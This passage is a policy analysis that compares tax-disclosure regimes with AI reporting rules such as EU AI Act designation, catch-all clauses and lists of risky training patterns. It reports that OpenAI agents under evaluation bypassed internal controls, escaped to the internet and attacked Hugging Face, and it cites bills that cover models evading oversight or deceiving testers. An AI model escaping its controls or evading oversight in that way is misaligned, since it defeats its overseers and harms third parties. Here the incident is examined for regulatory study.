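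The British hallmarks mostly depend on what a hypothetical person would do or think. Examples include whether a promoter might reasonably want to keep the scheme confidential, whether the scheme could command a premium fee, and what an informed observer would conclude from it. An American adviser can avoid the confidentiality category by leaving a confidentiality clause out of the contract. A British promoter who did the same would still have to report the scheme if others in that position would want secrecy. This makes the hallmark harder to evade, but the promoter has to judge what someone else would do.

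According to HMRC's *Tax avoidance disclosure statistics explanatory guidance*, the duty to disclose passes to the client if the promoter is abroad, if legal privilege prevents a lawyer from giving the information, or if the client devised the scheme. Without this rule, promoters could have avoided disclosure by moving their marketing companies offshore.

At first the regime covered only schemes that involved employment or certain financial products. In August 2006 the government extended it to the whole of income tax, corporation tax and capital gains tax. The number of disclosures fell by 43% that year, despite the wider scope.

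| Tax year | Scheme numbers issued | Disguised remuneration schemes disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 503 | 14 |
| 2005–06 | 607 | 5 |
| 2006–07 | 346 | 8 |
| 2007–08 | 277 | 11 |
| 2008–09 | 130 | 9 |
| 2009–10 | 177 | 12 |
| 2010–11 | 118 | 16 |
| 2011–12 | 129 | 26 |
| 2012–13 | 77 | 7 |
| 2013–14 | 38 | 5 |
| 2014–15 | 9 | 0 |
| 2015–16 | 13 | 0 |
| 2016–17 | 13 | 0 |
| 2017–18 | 15 | 0 |
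| 2018–19 | 16 | 0 |

These are HMRC's figures. Disguised remuneration schemes avoid tax on wages by paying workers through loans that nobody expects them to repay. The right-hand column includes only schemes that fell under a later charge on such loans.

### Why British disclosures fell

The government acted on many of the early reports. It enacted 101 pieces of legislation in response to disclosed schemes in 2007–08 and 40 the next year, according to Accountancy Age's *Less tax legislation needed as disclosure regime bites*. By 2010–11 the number was 17. Each change could close a gap that several promoters had used, and promoters who expected this had less reason to spend money on new designs. The early fall therefore probably reflects some real success.

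Pinsent Masons' *Tax avoidance scheme disclosures at record low* (2013) also attributes the decline to HMRC's tougher stance. The law firm's counts cover slightly different periods from HMRC's, but show the same trend.

The National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance tackling marketed avoidance schemes* was more critical. It agreed that the regime had reduced the opportunities for avoidance, but promoters had still disclosed more than 100 new schemes in each of the previous four years, and it found no evidence that people were using such schemes less. The number of disclosures shows how many designs reach HMRC but not how widely they are used, since a single design can have ten users or a thousand.

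The fall after 2013 is harder to explain as deterrence. HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2019 to 2020)* reports between 23,000 and 25,000 known users of avoidance schemes in each year from 2013–14 to 2016–17, while the annual count of new scheme numbers fell from 38 to 13.

HMRC attributes this to a change in the consequences of disclosure. Since 2014 it has been able to demand disputed tax before a court decides whether a scheme works. A scheme that was notifiable under DOTAS can meet one of the three conditions for such a demand. Disclosing a scheme therefore made it easier for HMRC to send the promoter's clients a large bill, which made the scheme harder to sell. This gave promoters a strong reason to decide that no hallmark applied.

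Some of the missing reports may not have been legally required. HMRC's *AHP3400*, a page of guidance for its staff, notes that people may be right not to disclose avoidance that falls outside the hallmarks. But the figures for disguised remuneration suggest widespread non-compliance. HMRC estimates that there were about 250 such schemes and that promoters disclosed 113, or 45%. The number of individuals who correctly declared a scheme on their tax returns fell from 1,030 in 2013–14 to 200 the next year.

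Forcing a promoter to disclose is slow. By April 2020 HMRC had taken six schemes to court for non-disclosure. It had won four cases, and two were undecided. In one of the cases HMRC won, the promoter, Hyrax Resourcing, had to hand over the names and addresses of more than 1,000 users. By September 2022 the number of successful challenges had risen to fourteen, according to Ross Martin's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK 2020-21*.

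Since 2021 HMRC has also been able to issue a number for a scheme that it reasonably suspects someone should have disclosed. It had used the power for 19 schemes by September 2022, more than promoters disclosed in any of the five years to 2019.

### The European Union's DAC6

The EU adopted its own disclosure rules for cross-border arrangements, known as DAC6, in 2018 as the fifth amendment to its Directive on Administrative Cooperation. Advisers, or taxpayers if no adviser has to report, must inform their national tax authority within 30 days, and the authorities share the reports through a central directory.

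The directive sorts its hallmarks into five categories.

| Category | Typical hallmarks | Main benefit test? |
|---|---|---|
| A: generic features | Confidentiality, a fee that depends on the tax saved, standardised documents | Yes |
| B: specific tax techniques | Buying a loss-making company for its losses, turning income into lightly taxed capital | Yes |
| C: cross-border payments | Deductible payments to a related company in a tax haven, claiming the same relief in two countries | For some |
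| D: hidden accounts and owners | Avoiding the exchange of bank data, chains of companies that conceal the owner | No |
| E: prices within a group | Transfers of assets or business activities between related companies | No |

Under the main benefit test, an arrangement is reportable only if a tax advantage is the main benefit, or one of the main benefits, that someone could reasonably expect from it. The test is meant to filter out ordinary business decisions. Hallmarks that aren't subject to it can apply whatever the motive. Under one hallmark in category E, for example, a group must report moving business from one country to another if the move more than halves the expected profits of the company that gives it up. Suppose an Irish subsidiary expects a profit of €10 million a year, but would expect only €4 million if the group moved production abroad to be closer to its customers. The group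 would have to report the move even if it paid more tax as a result.

Matheson's *Recasting DAC simplification meets political reality* argues that broad hallmarks have made ordinary commercial transactions reportable, especially group reorganisations. The UK regime avoids much of this problem because its version of the main benefit test applies to every hallmark.

### Are the hallmarks clear enough?

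Belgian lawyers' and tax advisers' organisations challenged the rules in 2020. Belgium's Constitutional Court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which upheld the directive on 29 July 2024 in case C-623/22 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Combating aggressive tax planning*, 2024). KPMG's *CJEU upholds DAC6 reporting obligations* reports that the Court rejected the challengers' objections to terms such as "arrangement" and "intermediary", to the hallmarks and to the way the 30-day period begins. The Court also found no breach of legal certainty or of the right to private life, according to Wouters (2024) in *Mandatory Disclosure Regime for Cross-Border Tax Planning Arrangements (DAC6)*.

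The case matters for any reporting rule that has open wording and carries penalties, because people must be able to foresee what the law will punish. European courts accept less precise wording in laws for professionals, who can take expert advice, so a duty on tax advisers meets this requirement more easily than a duty on the general public.

Officials can interpret a term differently even when it is clear enough to be legally valid. Four months after the judgment, the European Court of Auditors' *Combatting harmful tax regimes and corporate tax avoidance* (2024) criticised unclear definitions that member states interpreted differently. The auditors visited five countries and found that the tax authorities exchanged DAC6 reports but did little to check their quality or use them. All five countries had penalties for not reporting, but none had applied them. Ireland had not fined any advisers,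 according to The Irish Times' *Report criticises Ireland for not doing enough to tackle tax avoidance* (2024).

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 2011/16/EU on administrative cooperation* (2025) acknowledged that the drafters had deliberately kept the main benefit test and some hallmarks broad to cover every potentially harmful arrangement. This led to both overreporting and underreporting. The evaluation estimated that the exchange of tax information as a whole brings in about €6.8 billion a year, but this counts only gains from older rules on income, bank accounts and multinational companies, with no separate amount for DAC6. DAC6 reports may still help officials decide whom to audit, but that benefit is hard to measure in euros.

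In June 2026 the European Commission proposed narrowing the rules. Its *Proposal for a Council Directive on administrative cooperation* (2026) would delete category A and exempt most arrangements of large groups that already pay the 15% global minimum tax. The Commission expects that removing low-value reports would cut the total volume by 35% and save companies €40 million a year. Exempting about 3,000 multinational groups would save them €300 million. Most of the saving would therefore come from changing who has to report rather than from improving the hallmarks.

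The proposal would also delay the reports. Suppose an adviser offers a finished scheme on 1 March and a client signs the first binding contract on 1 June. Under the present rules, the adviser has to report by 31 March. Under the proposal, the adviser would have 90 days from the first step of implementation, in this case the contract, so the report would be due on 30 August. The Commission wants more complete reports and fewer reports about plans that nobody carries out. But tax authorities would lose the chance to react before the first clients have used a scheme.

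The proposal would keep the hallmark that covers most group reorganisations. According to Orbitax, it would also keep one on companies without real business activity, and the Council could take up to five years after the directive enters into force to define such activity. The proposal needs the agreement of all member states. Matheson's *The DAC Recast delivering meaningful tax simplification* (2026) calls the Irish presidency's aim of a political agreement by the end of 2026 ambitious.

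### Lists against hallmarks

Hallmarks are clearly faster than lists when people comply. A British promoter must report a new design within five days of first marketing it, while the IRS took seven years to list the easement deals. But more than half of the disguised remuneration schemes were never reported to HMRC. Under a hallmark, promoters have to classify their own products, and their answer depends partly on what they stand to lose by reporting. They have less room to argue about a scheme that is on a list, although the listing comes later.

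A list also gives more certainty to people whose transactions resemble nothing on it. They only have to check the roughly three dozen entries on the American list, whereas a European group has to consider several hallmarks whenever it reorganises. The American rule also covers transactions "substantially similar" to an entry, which reduces this certainty, but mainly for people whose transactions are already close to one.

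The volume of reports depends less on whether a regime uses lists or hallmarks than on how broadly it defines them. The UK, which requires a tax motive in every case and gives each scheme one number for all its users, issued only 607 numbers in its busiest year. DAC6 covers some arrangements without any tax motive, and VATupdate's *Is DAC6 partially invalid* (2023) mentions several thousand reports in the Netherlands alone in less than two years. The figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a purpose test and a single number for each pattern can keep an open regime manageable.

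Lists and hallmarks both lead to litigation, but at different points. Opponents of a list can challenge each new entry, and the IRS has had to defend its procedure and evidence for one scheme after another. Losing one of these cases removes only that entry. Opponents of hallmarks have one main chance to challenge the wording, and a successful challenge could have disabled most of DAC6. If the wording survives, the authority still has to go to court against individual promoters to show that a hallmark applied.

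The OECD's 2015 guidance on mandatory disclosure recommended combining generic and specific hallmarks, because generic ones can reveal new schemes, while specific ones let a government ask about particular known risks. The American and British systems have each moved some way towards this. The IRS has a few hallmarks alongside its list, and HMRC can now assign a reference number to a suspected scheme that no promoter has reported. The British power is useful because officials can add a scheme on reasonable suspicion, without a new regulation, and the hallmarks that justify the entry are already law.

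## Catch-all clauses in AI law

The British tax authority can assign a reference number to a scheme that no promoter has disclosed, but only if it suspects that the scheme matches a hallmark. A catch-all clause is broader because it covers cases that fall below the numerical threshold and match nothing on the list. It identifies them by a general quality, such as how capable or dangerous a model is, so someone has to judge whether a particular model has that quality.

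Under a self-applied clause, the developer judges whether its model has the quality the clause describes. Its duty begins as soon as the model has that quality, even if nobody has noticed, and a developer that judges wrongly has broken the law. A designation power leaves the judgement to a regulator, and the developer has no extra duties until the regulator decides. A power to change a compute threshold is not a catch-all clause, because it only replaces one fixed rule with another.

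### How the European Commission can designate a model

The European Commission's *Article 51* gives two ways for a general-purpose model to enter the EU AI Act's systemic-risk class. The first is to have high-impact capabilities. Below 10^25 FLOP, the provider has to judge for itself whether its model matches the most advanced ones. The second is a decision by the Commission that the model has equivalent "capabilities or an impact".

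The word "impact" widens the power considerably. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from other models with an equivalent impact. A model one generation behind the most advanced could therefore qualify if enough businesses depended on it.

The Commission has to base its decision on seven criteria, which appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII*.

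| Criterion | When the provider can know it |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Before training |
| Quality or size of the training data | Before training |
| Training computation, or its cost, duration or energy use | Before training, as an estimate |
| Types of input and output | Before training |
| Test results, including adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Once there is a model to test |
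| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | After release |
| Number of registered end users | After release |

The Annex does not specify how much weight each criterion has, and its only fixed value is 10,000 business users. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* shows that the Act's preamble calls for an "overall assessment". A provider can therefore work through the whole list and still not know what the Commission will decide.

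The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Brussels Times reported in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* that the panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August 2026. Under Article 90 of the *EU AI Act*, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51. Panel members might notice, for example, that a small model had done as well as the leading ones in a published test. The panel must give reasons for its alert, and only the Commission can designate the model.

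When the European Commission designates a model under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the model comes under the Act's heavier duties. The designation gives no early warning of a training run, because the Commission must already know about the model.

### Rebuttal and reassessment

A provider that uses its notice to contest the classification has to prove that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Orrick reports that the Commission will consider how far the computation exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects the model's achieved or expected capabilities. In a year when the largest runs use 10^27 FLOP, a provider would have a fair chance with a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but would need a much stronger argument for one trained with 3 × 10^26.

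Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* says the provider must show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. On that reading, good safeguards would not remove a highly capable model from the systemic-risk class, although the words "does not present [...] systemic risks" in Article 52 leave some room to argue that they should.

Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the model counts as having systemic risk from the moment it met the condition. A provider that put off its safety tests while waiting four months for a decision could therefore have been in breach for all four months.

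A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The request must give reasons that have arisen since the decision, so the provider cannot simply repeat its earlier arguments. If the Commission designated a model on 1 March, the provider could apply on 1 September and argue, for instance, that newer models were now far more capable.

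The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A search up to early December 2026 found no such list, no designation and no successful rebuttal. This is weak evidence about how willing the Commission is to designate models, because the leading companies' best models are probably above 10^25 FLOP and already in the class, and the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months.

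A more serious weakness is that the Commission may know little about incidents. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission had received incident reports from AI companies but lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their AI agents were doing.

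### California's equivalence clause

California came close to adopting a self-applied clause. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the bill's early text also covered any model that its developer could expect to perform as well as one trained with that much computation. The clause didn't require an agency to decide first, so a developer with an unusually efficient method would have had to recognise for itself that its model performed well enough to be covered.

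The final text of the California Legislature's bill has no catch-all clause. It covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the cost condition was not in the original bill. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million pays for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the bill would have missed some runs above its compute threshold.

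The equivalence clause may have been dropped because it conflicted with the cost condition, though the final text gives no reason. Suppose the clause compared new models with one trained on 10^26 operations in 2024, and the computation needed for the same performance fell threefold a year. By 2026 a developer could match that model with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which would cost around $8 million at 2024 prices, and by 2028 it would cost less than $1 million. The clause would have covered more small companies every year, while the cost condition was meant to guarantee that the bill would never apply to them. Legislators who wanted to reassure start-ups would have had difficulty keeping both.

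The state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not removed the cost condition, so it could not have extended the bill to a model that was cheap to train, however dangerous the model was. The bill's definition of critical harm still ended with an open-ended phrase, "other grave harms" as severe as those it listed, such as harms from mass-casualty weapons. This phrase widened the range of harms that developers of covered models had to guard against, but it did not extend the bill to more models.

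Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered. The equivalence clause would have partly addressed this objection, but it suited small models with broad abilities better than specialised ones, which may do badly on general tests.

### The case for an open clause

Supporters of a catch-all clause reason roughly as follows:

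1. Developers will find dangerous ways to train or use models that lawmakers have not foreseen.
2. Numbers and lists reflect what lawmakers knew when they wrote them.
3. Lawmakers cannot update them before a new danger causes serious harm.
4. Missing such a danger would be worse than wrongly covering some harmless models.
5. The law therefore needs a provision that can apply to a case nobody has described.

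Good evidence supports the first premise. Training methods change so fast that Erben and colleagues thought they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and no compute threshold describes that kind of danger.

The second premise is true of a compute threshold but less so of a well-written hallmark, which can cover a scheme that officials have never seen. A list of broad features could cover some of the same cases as a catch-all clause while giving developers more guidance.

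Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. If a regulator could revise its thresholds and lists within weeks, it could deal with new patterns as they appeared. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to change both the quantity a threshold measures and its value. But the IRS took seven years to list the easement deals, and even the European Commission's faster procedure for changing the compute threshold would take months, while a model can go from first tests to public release in less time.

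The fourth premise is easiest to accept when the clause triggers only a light duty, as with a low compute threshold.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion doesn't settle who should apply the clause. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* praises the AI Act for assessing models by their capabilities and potential impact rather than against a fixed list of technologies. That approach lets the Commission respond to a new danger, but someone has to discover the danger first.

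### Objections and replies

People should be able to find out what the law requires before they can be punished for breaking it. American courts can strike down a penal law so vague that people have to guess at its meaning, and a duty to report any model "as capable as the best" is nearly that vague. The EU court ruling that upheld DAC6's open wording gives defenders of such a duty some support, but it is more helpful if the duty begins once the developer has test results. A tax adviser classifies a finished scheme with its terms on paper, whereas a developer might otherwise have to predict the abilities of a model it has not trained. Lawmakers could also let developers ask the regulator in advance whether they must report, and protect those who rely on the answer.

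Designation largely solves the problem of fair notice, as long as new duties start only on the day of the decision. But it gives officials discretion, which they might use to target an unpopular company or spare a powerful one. President Trump has already accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The AI Act offers some protection through its criteria, its right to reassessment and the independence of its scientific panel. The rules on EUR-Lex bar panel members from having ties to AI providers. These safeguards work better against an unfair designation than against inaction, because nobody can demand a reassessment of a decision that the Commission never made.

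Developers are more likely to report too little than too much, as happened with British tax schemes, because they would be reporting on themselves. Critics may still expect them to report everything as a precaution, as banks do under their duty to report suspicious transactions. If 60 companies each reported 25 doubtful models a year and an official spent two hours on each notice, the 1,500 notices would take 3,000 hours, or about two full-time jobs.

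The burden on small developers is a stronger objection. To apply an equivalence clause, a company has to compare its model with the best in the world, which requires expert testing and access to its competitors' models. A large company does this anyway. For a start-up with ten employees, the comparison could cost more than filing the report. A minimum of 10^24 operations, or about $700,000 of rented computing at Heim and Koessler's prices, would exempt the smallest developers and still cover models trained with a hundredth of the computation set by the American threshold. Designation costs a small company nothing unless the regulator takes an interest in it.

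### Three invented models

Suppose a company spends about $3.5 million on computing to train a specialised model to break into computer systems, using 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The model would be below the European and American thresholds. A clause like California's would cover it only if the comparison used cyber tests, because on a broad set of tests it would probably do much worse than a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, even if it was better at hacking.

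The European Commission could designate the model only if it is general-purpose. Its training compute is well above the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission normally assumes this, but the model must also be able to generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The Act's definition also requires "significant generality". If the company started from an ordinary language model, its product could probably still write essays and answer questions, and the Commission would have a good case. A model that could only find software flaws might escape designation, although the Act's preamble names offensive cyber capabilities among the systemic risks.

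Suppose a weather service uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that only forecasts the weather. This is twenty times the European threshold, but the presumption applies only to general-purpose models, so the service should not need to file a rebuttal. California's current law also excludes the model, because a frontier model has to be broadly capable. The final version of SB 1047 had no such condition. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the run would cost $140 million, enough for the bill to cover the model and require its developer to prepare a full shutdown procedure before training. A catch-all clause cannot correct this kind of overinclusion, because it only adds models. Correcting it requires a narrower definition or a way for the developer to contest coverage.

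The hardest case is a company that trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, finds that it performs as well as the best in the world, and uses it only for its own research. A self-applied clause could cover the model if the duties did not depend on release. SB 1047, for example, required developers to meet security duties before training a covered model and to assess the model before using it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. Under the early equivalence clause, the company would have had to predict the model's performance to meet the security duties on time.

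The AI Act's research exemption makes the EU's power much weaker here. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the exemption is also part of the definition of a general-purpose model, so the EU may be unable to designate a model that never reaches the market, however capable it is.

The Commission is now examining how far the research exemption extends. It sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks their agents carried out during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers argue the exemption places such testing outside the Act. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told journalists that the rules do not apply during testing, but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission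 planned formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, and could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

If the official's reading prevails, the Commission would have no authority over the secret model until the model caused trouble outside the company. Before then, any report would have to come from the developer or an employee.

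| Model | What the developer must know under a self-applied clause, and when | What the regulator must know to designate it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber model, 5 × 10^24 FLOP | How it compares with leading models on the tests that count, by the end of training | That it exists, how general it is and how well it attacks systems; ideally before release, but perhaps only after an attack |
| Weather model, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | That it can do only one kind of task, before training | Nothing, unless the developer later gives it broader abilities |
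| Internal model, 8 × 10^24 FLOP | Its likely performance before training, and its test results before staff use it | That it exists and has affected the EU market, probably only after an incident |

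## Whether a list of risky training patterns can be kept current

A list of risky training patterns could extend reporting rules to some dangerous models below the compute thresholds without anyone having to judge how capable the models are. If an official list included training a model to break into computer systems, the developer of a small hacking model would know before training started that it had to report the run. No AI law now in force contains such a list.

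The lists in existing laws don't describe training patterns. The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and California's SB 53 lists safety incidents. A developer can check a product against the first list and an accident against the second, but can't use either to decide whether to report a planned training run.

### Partial lists and proposals

Executive Order 14110 came closest to listing a risky training pattern. It set the reporting threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Biological sequences are strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins, and a model trained on them might help someone design a dangerous virus or toxin. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of that size costs about $70,000, so the rule could have covered a well-funded university laboratory.

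The order thus combined a named kind of training with a minimum amount of computation, which left out small experiments. Its weak point was the word "primarily". A company that trained a general-purpose model with 10^25 operations and spent 5% of them on biological sequences would have used 5 × 10^23 operations on that data, five times the biological threshold, without having to report. The threshold ended with the order in January 2025.

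The Commerce Department publishes red flags, as FinCEN does for banks, but they concern who the customers are and what they do with the chips or services they buy, not how they train models. In May 2025 it issued a set for companies that export advanced AI chips. One is a data centre that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run the chips it ordered, which suggests that the chips are going elsewhere. Commerce expects the seller to investigate such a sign before shipping. Its January 2024 proposal for cloud companies used the same idea, and would have exempted a company from checking foreign customers' identities if it had an approved programme for spotting signs of abuse.

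A policy statement that Commerce issued alongside the May 2025 guidance goes a little further by addressing the purpose of training. It warns that a company may need an export licence if it knows that a customer based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, will use the chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. But this is a licence requirement, not a reporting requirement, and it depends on knowledge that a cloud company rarely has.

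In Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in June 2026 that lists reportable events and abilities. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that the bill, H.R. 9477, went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce without a co-sponsor. According to PolicyRisk, a service that tracks legislation, developers would have seven days to notify the government of, among other things:

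- attempts by a model to evade oversight or deceive the people testing it
- theft of a model's weights
- capabilities that enable cyberattacks
- unprompted automation of AI research with serious security implications
- help with making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

A Senate bill, S. 4656, has a similar list of "materially concerning model behavior" (GovInfo). Both bills describe what a model does or can do, so neither would give notice of a planned training run. Other federal proposals have the same limit. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a proposed ban on "superintelligence", which the ban's sponsors define by comparing a system's abilities with those of humans.

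The closest proposal to a list of training activities comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, IFP suggests that officials specify which research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. It does not choose the activities, and says only that they might be those above a certain speed or aimed at particular capabilities. Passing a threshold would bring incentives to move staff and computing power to other work, such as safety research. A legislature could attach a reporting duty to the same list, but someone would first have to choose the activities.

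### What makes an entry usable

An entry on the list needs an observable feature, someone who can observe it and whom the law can require to report it, and a reason to connect the feature with danger. The biological threshold met all three requirements, because a developer knows what data it has collected and biologists could explain the concern. "Training that makes a model deceptive" would not meet the first requirement, because a model may learn to deceive during training that nobody designed for that purpose, and the developer may not notice.

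Training on offensive cyber tasks is a more promising candidate for the list. In this reinforcement learning, a model tries to break into a practice system, and a program gives it a high score if it succeeds. Engineers have to build or buy the practice systems and write the scoring rule, so the developer knows it is doing this training and has records of it. A supplier of practice systems may also know, but a cloud company usually doesn't, because the work looks like any other use of its chips.

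A model that learns to break into practice systems can try to break into real ones, but security companies use the same exercises to train models that find and repair weaknesses. A minimum amount of compute would exempt the smallest projects. If the entry began at 10^23 operations and a developer used 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, it would have to report once cyber tasks took more than 5% of that stage. Large defensive projects would remain reportable, which is tolerable if the duty is only a short notice. The entry would still miss a model that became good at hacking through ordinary programming exercises.

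An entry for runs in which an AI system directs the research would be much harder to apply. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that several leading laboratories say AI generates most of their new code. But no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. Most current practice falls between these two cases. An AI system might suggest an experiment, write the code and interpret the results while a person approves each step, and two companies could reasonably disagree about whether the AI or the person was directing the work.

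Officials also lack the figures they would need to set a threshold. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of how much computation goes to AI-directed experiments or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. IFP suggests measuring the ratio of computation used for AI-designed and human-designed experiments, and how often people review each type of task. A list entry based on such measures could cover any model for which more than half of the supporting experiments started without a person's approval. The developer's records would show this, but people can approve experiments with little review. A researcher who approved 400 experiments in an eight-hour day would spend an average of 72 seconds on each, and all of them would still count as human-directed.

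The *AI Incident Reporting Act* bill (Office of Rep. Moran, 2026) avoids the word "directs", but it covers evidence that a model can speed up or automate AI research "when unprompted". A company that tells its agents to design its next model has prompted them, so the most deliberate kind of automation could fall outside the entry.

Evidence about the danger is mixed too. IFP describes an open-ended AI safety project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. But it also reports that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August 2026. Sarma and colleagues describe a risk that does not depend on acceleration. An attacker who took control of a research agent would have an insider's access to a laboratory's code, data and models, and could influence the systems the agent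 helps to build.

The cyber entry could work if it set a minimum amount and imposed only a light duty. For AI-directed research, a regularly reported figure would be better than a list entry, because it would show gradual change without requiring anyone to say when AI took over directing the research. California's proposed quarterly reports take this approach.

### How much a late entry misses

Even a well-written entry covers nothing until it is on the list. Suppose developers use a pattern at an even rate for T months and then abandon it, and officials list it L months after its first use. If L is no greater than T,

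share of use that goes unreported = L ÷ T

If the listing delay (L) is longer than the time a pattern lasts (T), all use of the pattern goes unreported. If the delay is 18 months and the pattern lasts 24 months, the unreported share is 18 ÷ 24, or 75%.

| Listing delay | Pattern lasts 12 months | Pattern lasts 24 months | Pattern lasts 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 12.5% | 6% |
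| 6 months | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 18 months | 100% | 75% | 37.5% |

Eighteen months is a realistic delay for a legislature. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and a California law passed in response would take effect by default in January 2028, about eighteen months later. The useful life of a training method is harder to estimate, and 24 months is only an assumption.

Use of a method is rarely even over time. If a method starts with one developer and its use grows in proportion to time, the unreported share is (L ÷ T)^2, or 56% in the same example. If use is heaviest at the start and declines steadily to zero, the share is 1 − (1 − L ÷ T)^2, or 94%. Growth seems more likely than decline for a successful method. However, the formula counts every run equally, and the first developers to use a new method may be those with the most capable models. The unreported 56% could then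 include most of the runs that officials would have wanted to know about.

Developers may also change their methods once they see the entry. If half of the remaining use in the original example moved to an unlisted variant, the share that officials heard about would fall from 25% to 12.5%.

American tax rules reduce the damage from late listing by requiring taxpayers to report transactions they made before the listing. Suppose developers start one run a month with a risky pattern for 24 months, and officials list the pattern at month 18. Without a similar rule, officials would learn of only the six later runs, but with one they would also learn of the 18 earlier runs. Reports on those earlier runs would arrive an average of nine months after the runs started, and if each run lasts five months, about 13 of the 18 would already have ended. A rule that reached back only 12 months would cover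 12 of the earlier runs and miss six.

Late reports can still show how far a method has spread and which models it produced, which would help officials decide whether to keep the method on the list. But they come too late for anyone to improve security during the run, and nobody can recall the weights if the developer has already published them. A tax authority loses less from the same delay because it can often still collect the tax.

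### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack is a useful test of lists and incident rules. According to a September 2026 CNA explainer, OpenAI said that its agents, which were under evaluation at the time, had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure.

Someone drafting a catalogue in 2025 would probably have included offensive cyber training, since SB 53, passed that year, already mentions AI cyberattacks. They would have been much less likely to describe a large group of agents breaking out of a test together. That event also happened during an evaluation, so a catalogue limited to training runs could have missed it however well its drafters understood the risk. If the catalogue had listed offensive cyber training and OpenAI had trained the model on such tasks, officials might have known that a model with hacking skills existed,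 but they would not have learned that its test environment was insecure.

No reporting duty clearly applied to the incident either. CNA found no broad federal requirement to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that has not caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but OpenAI was privately owned. State data-breach laws apply only when certain personal information is exposed, and New York's and Illinois's AI laws had not taken effect. In Europe, the scope of the research exemption is still disputed.

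IFP concludes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which its model hacked other companies. SB 53 was in force at the time, but most of its incident categories require actual harm. OpenAI's test was not designed to provoke deception, so the category for models that deceive their developers might have applied, but only if the deception had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk.

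Even a reportable incident would have produced only a short report. According to the codified text on Counsel Stack, the report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident was associated with internal use. It doesn't have to explain how the developer trained the model, so officials could receive several reports without learning that the same training method led to the incidents. Adding a question about recent training would help officials find candidates for a list of risky patterns.

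California then began to revise its definition. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that in his September order, the governor considered adding loss-of-control incidents such as this one. Wiblin explains that the November recommendations would require companies to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. CalMatters adds that the recommendations would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

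Moran's bill suggests that a list can cover an event its drafters did not foresee. He introduced it weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack, yet its entry on attempts to evade oversight fits agents that bypassed their developer's controls. The drafters did not have to predict the number of agents, their target or their method. If the bill had been law and its detailed conditions had been met, OpenAI would have had seven days to report. Descriptions of behaviour therefore stay current longer than descriptions of training methods, but a developer can report behaviour only after it occurs.

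### Ways to shorten the delay

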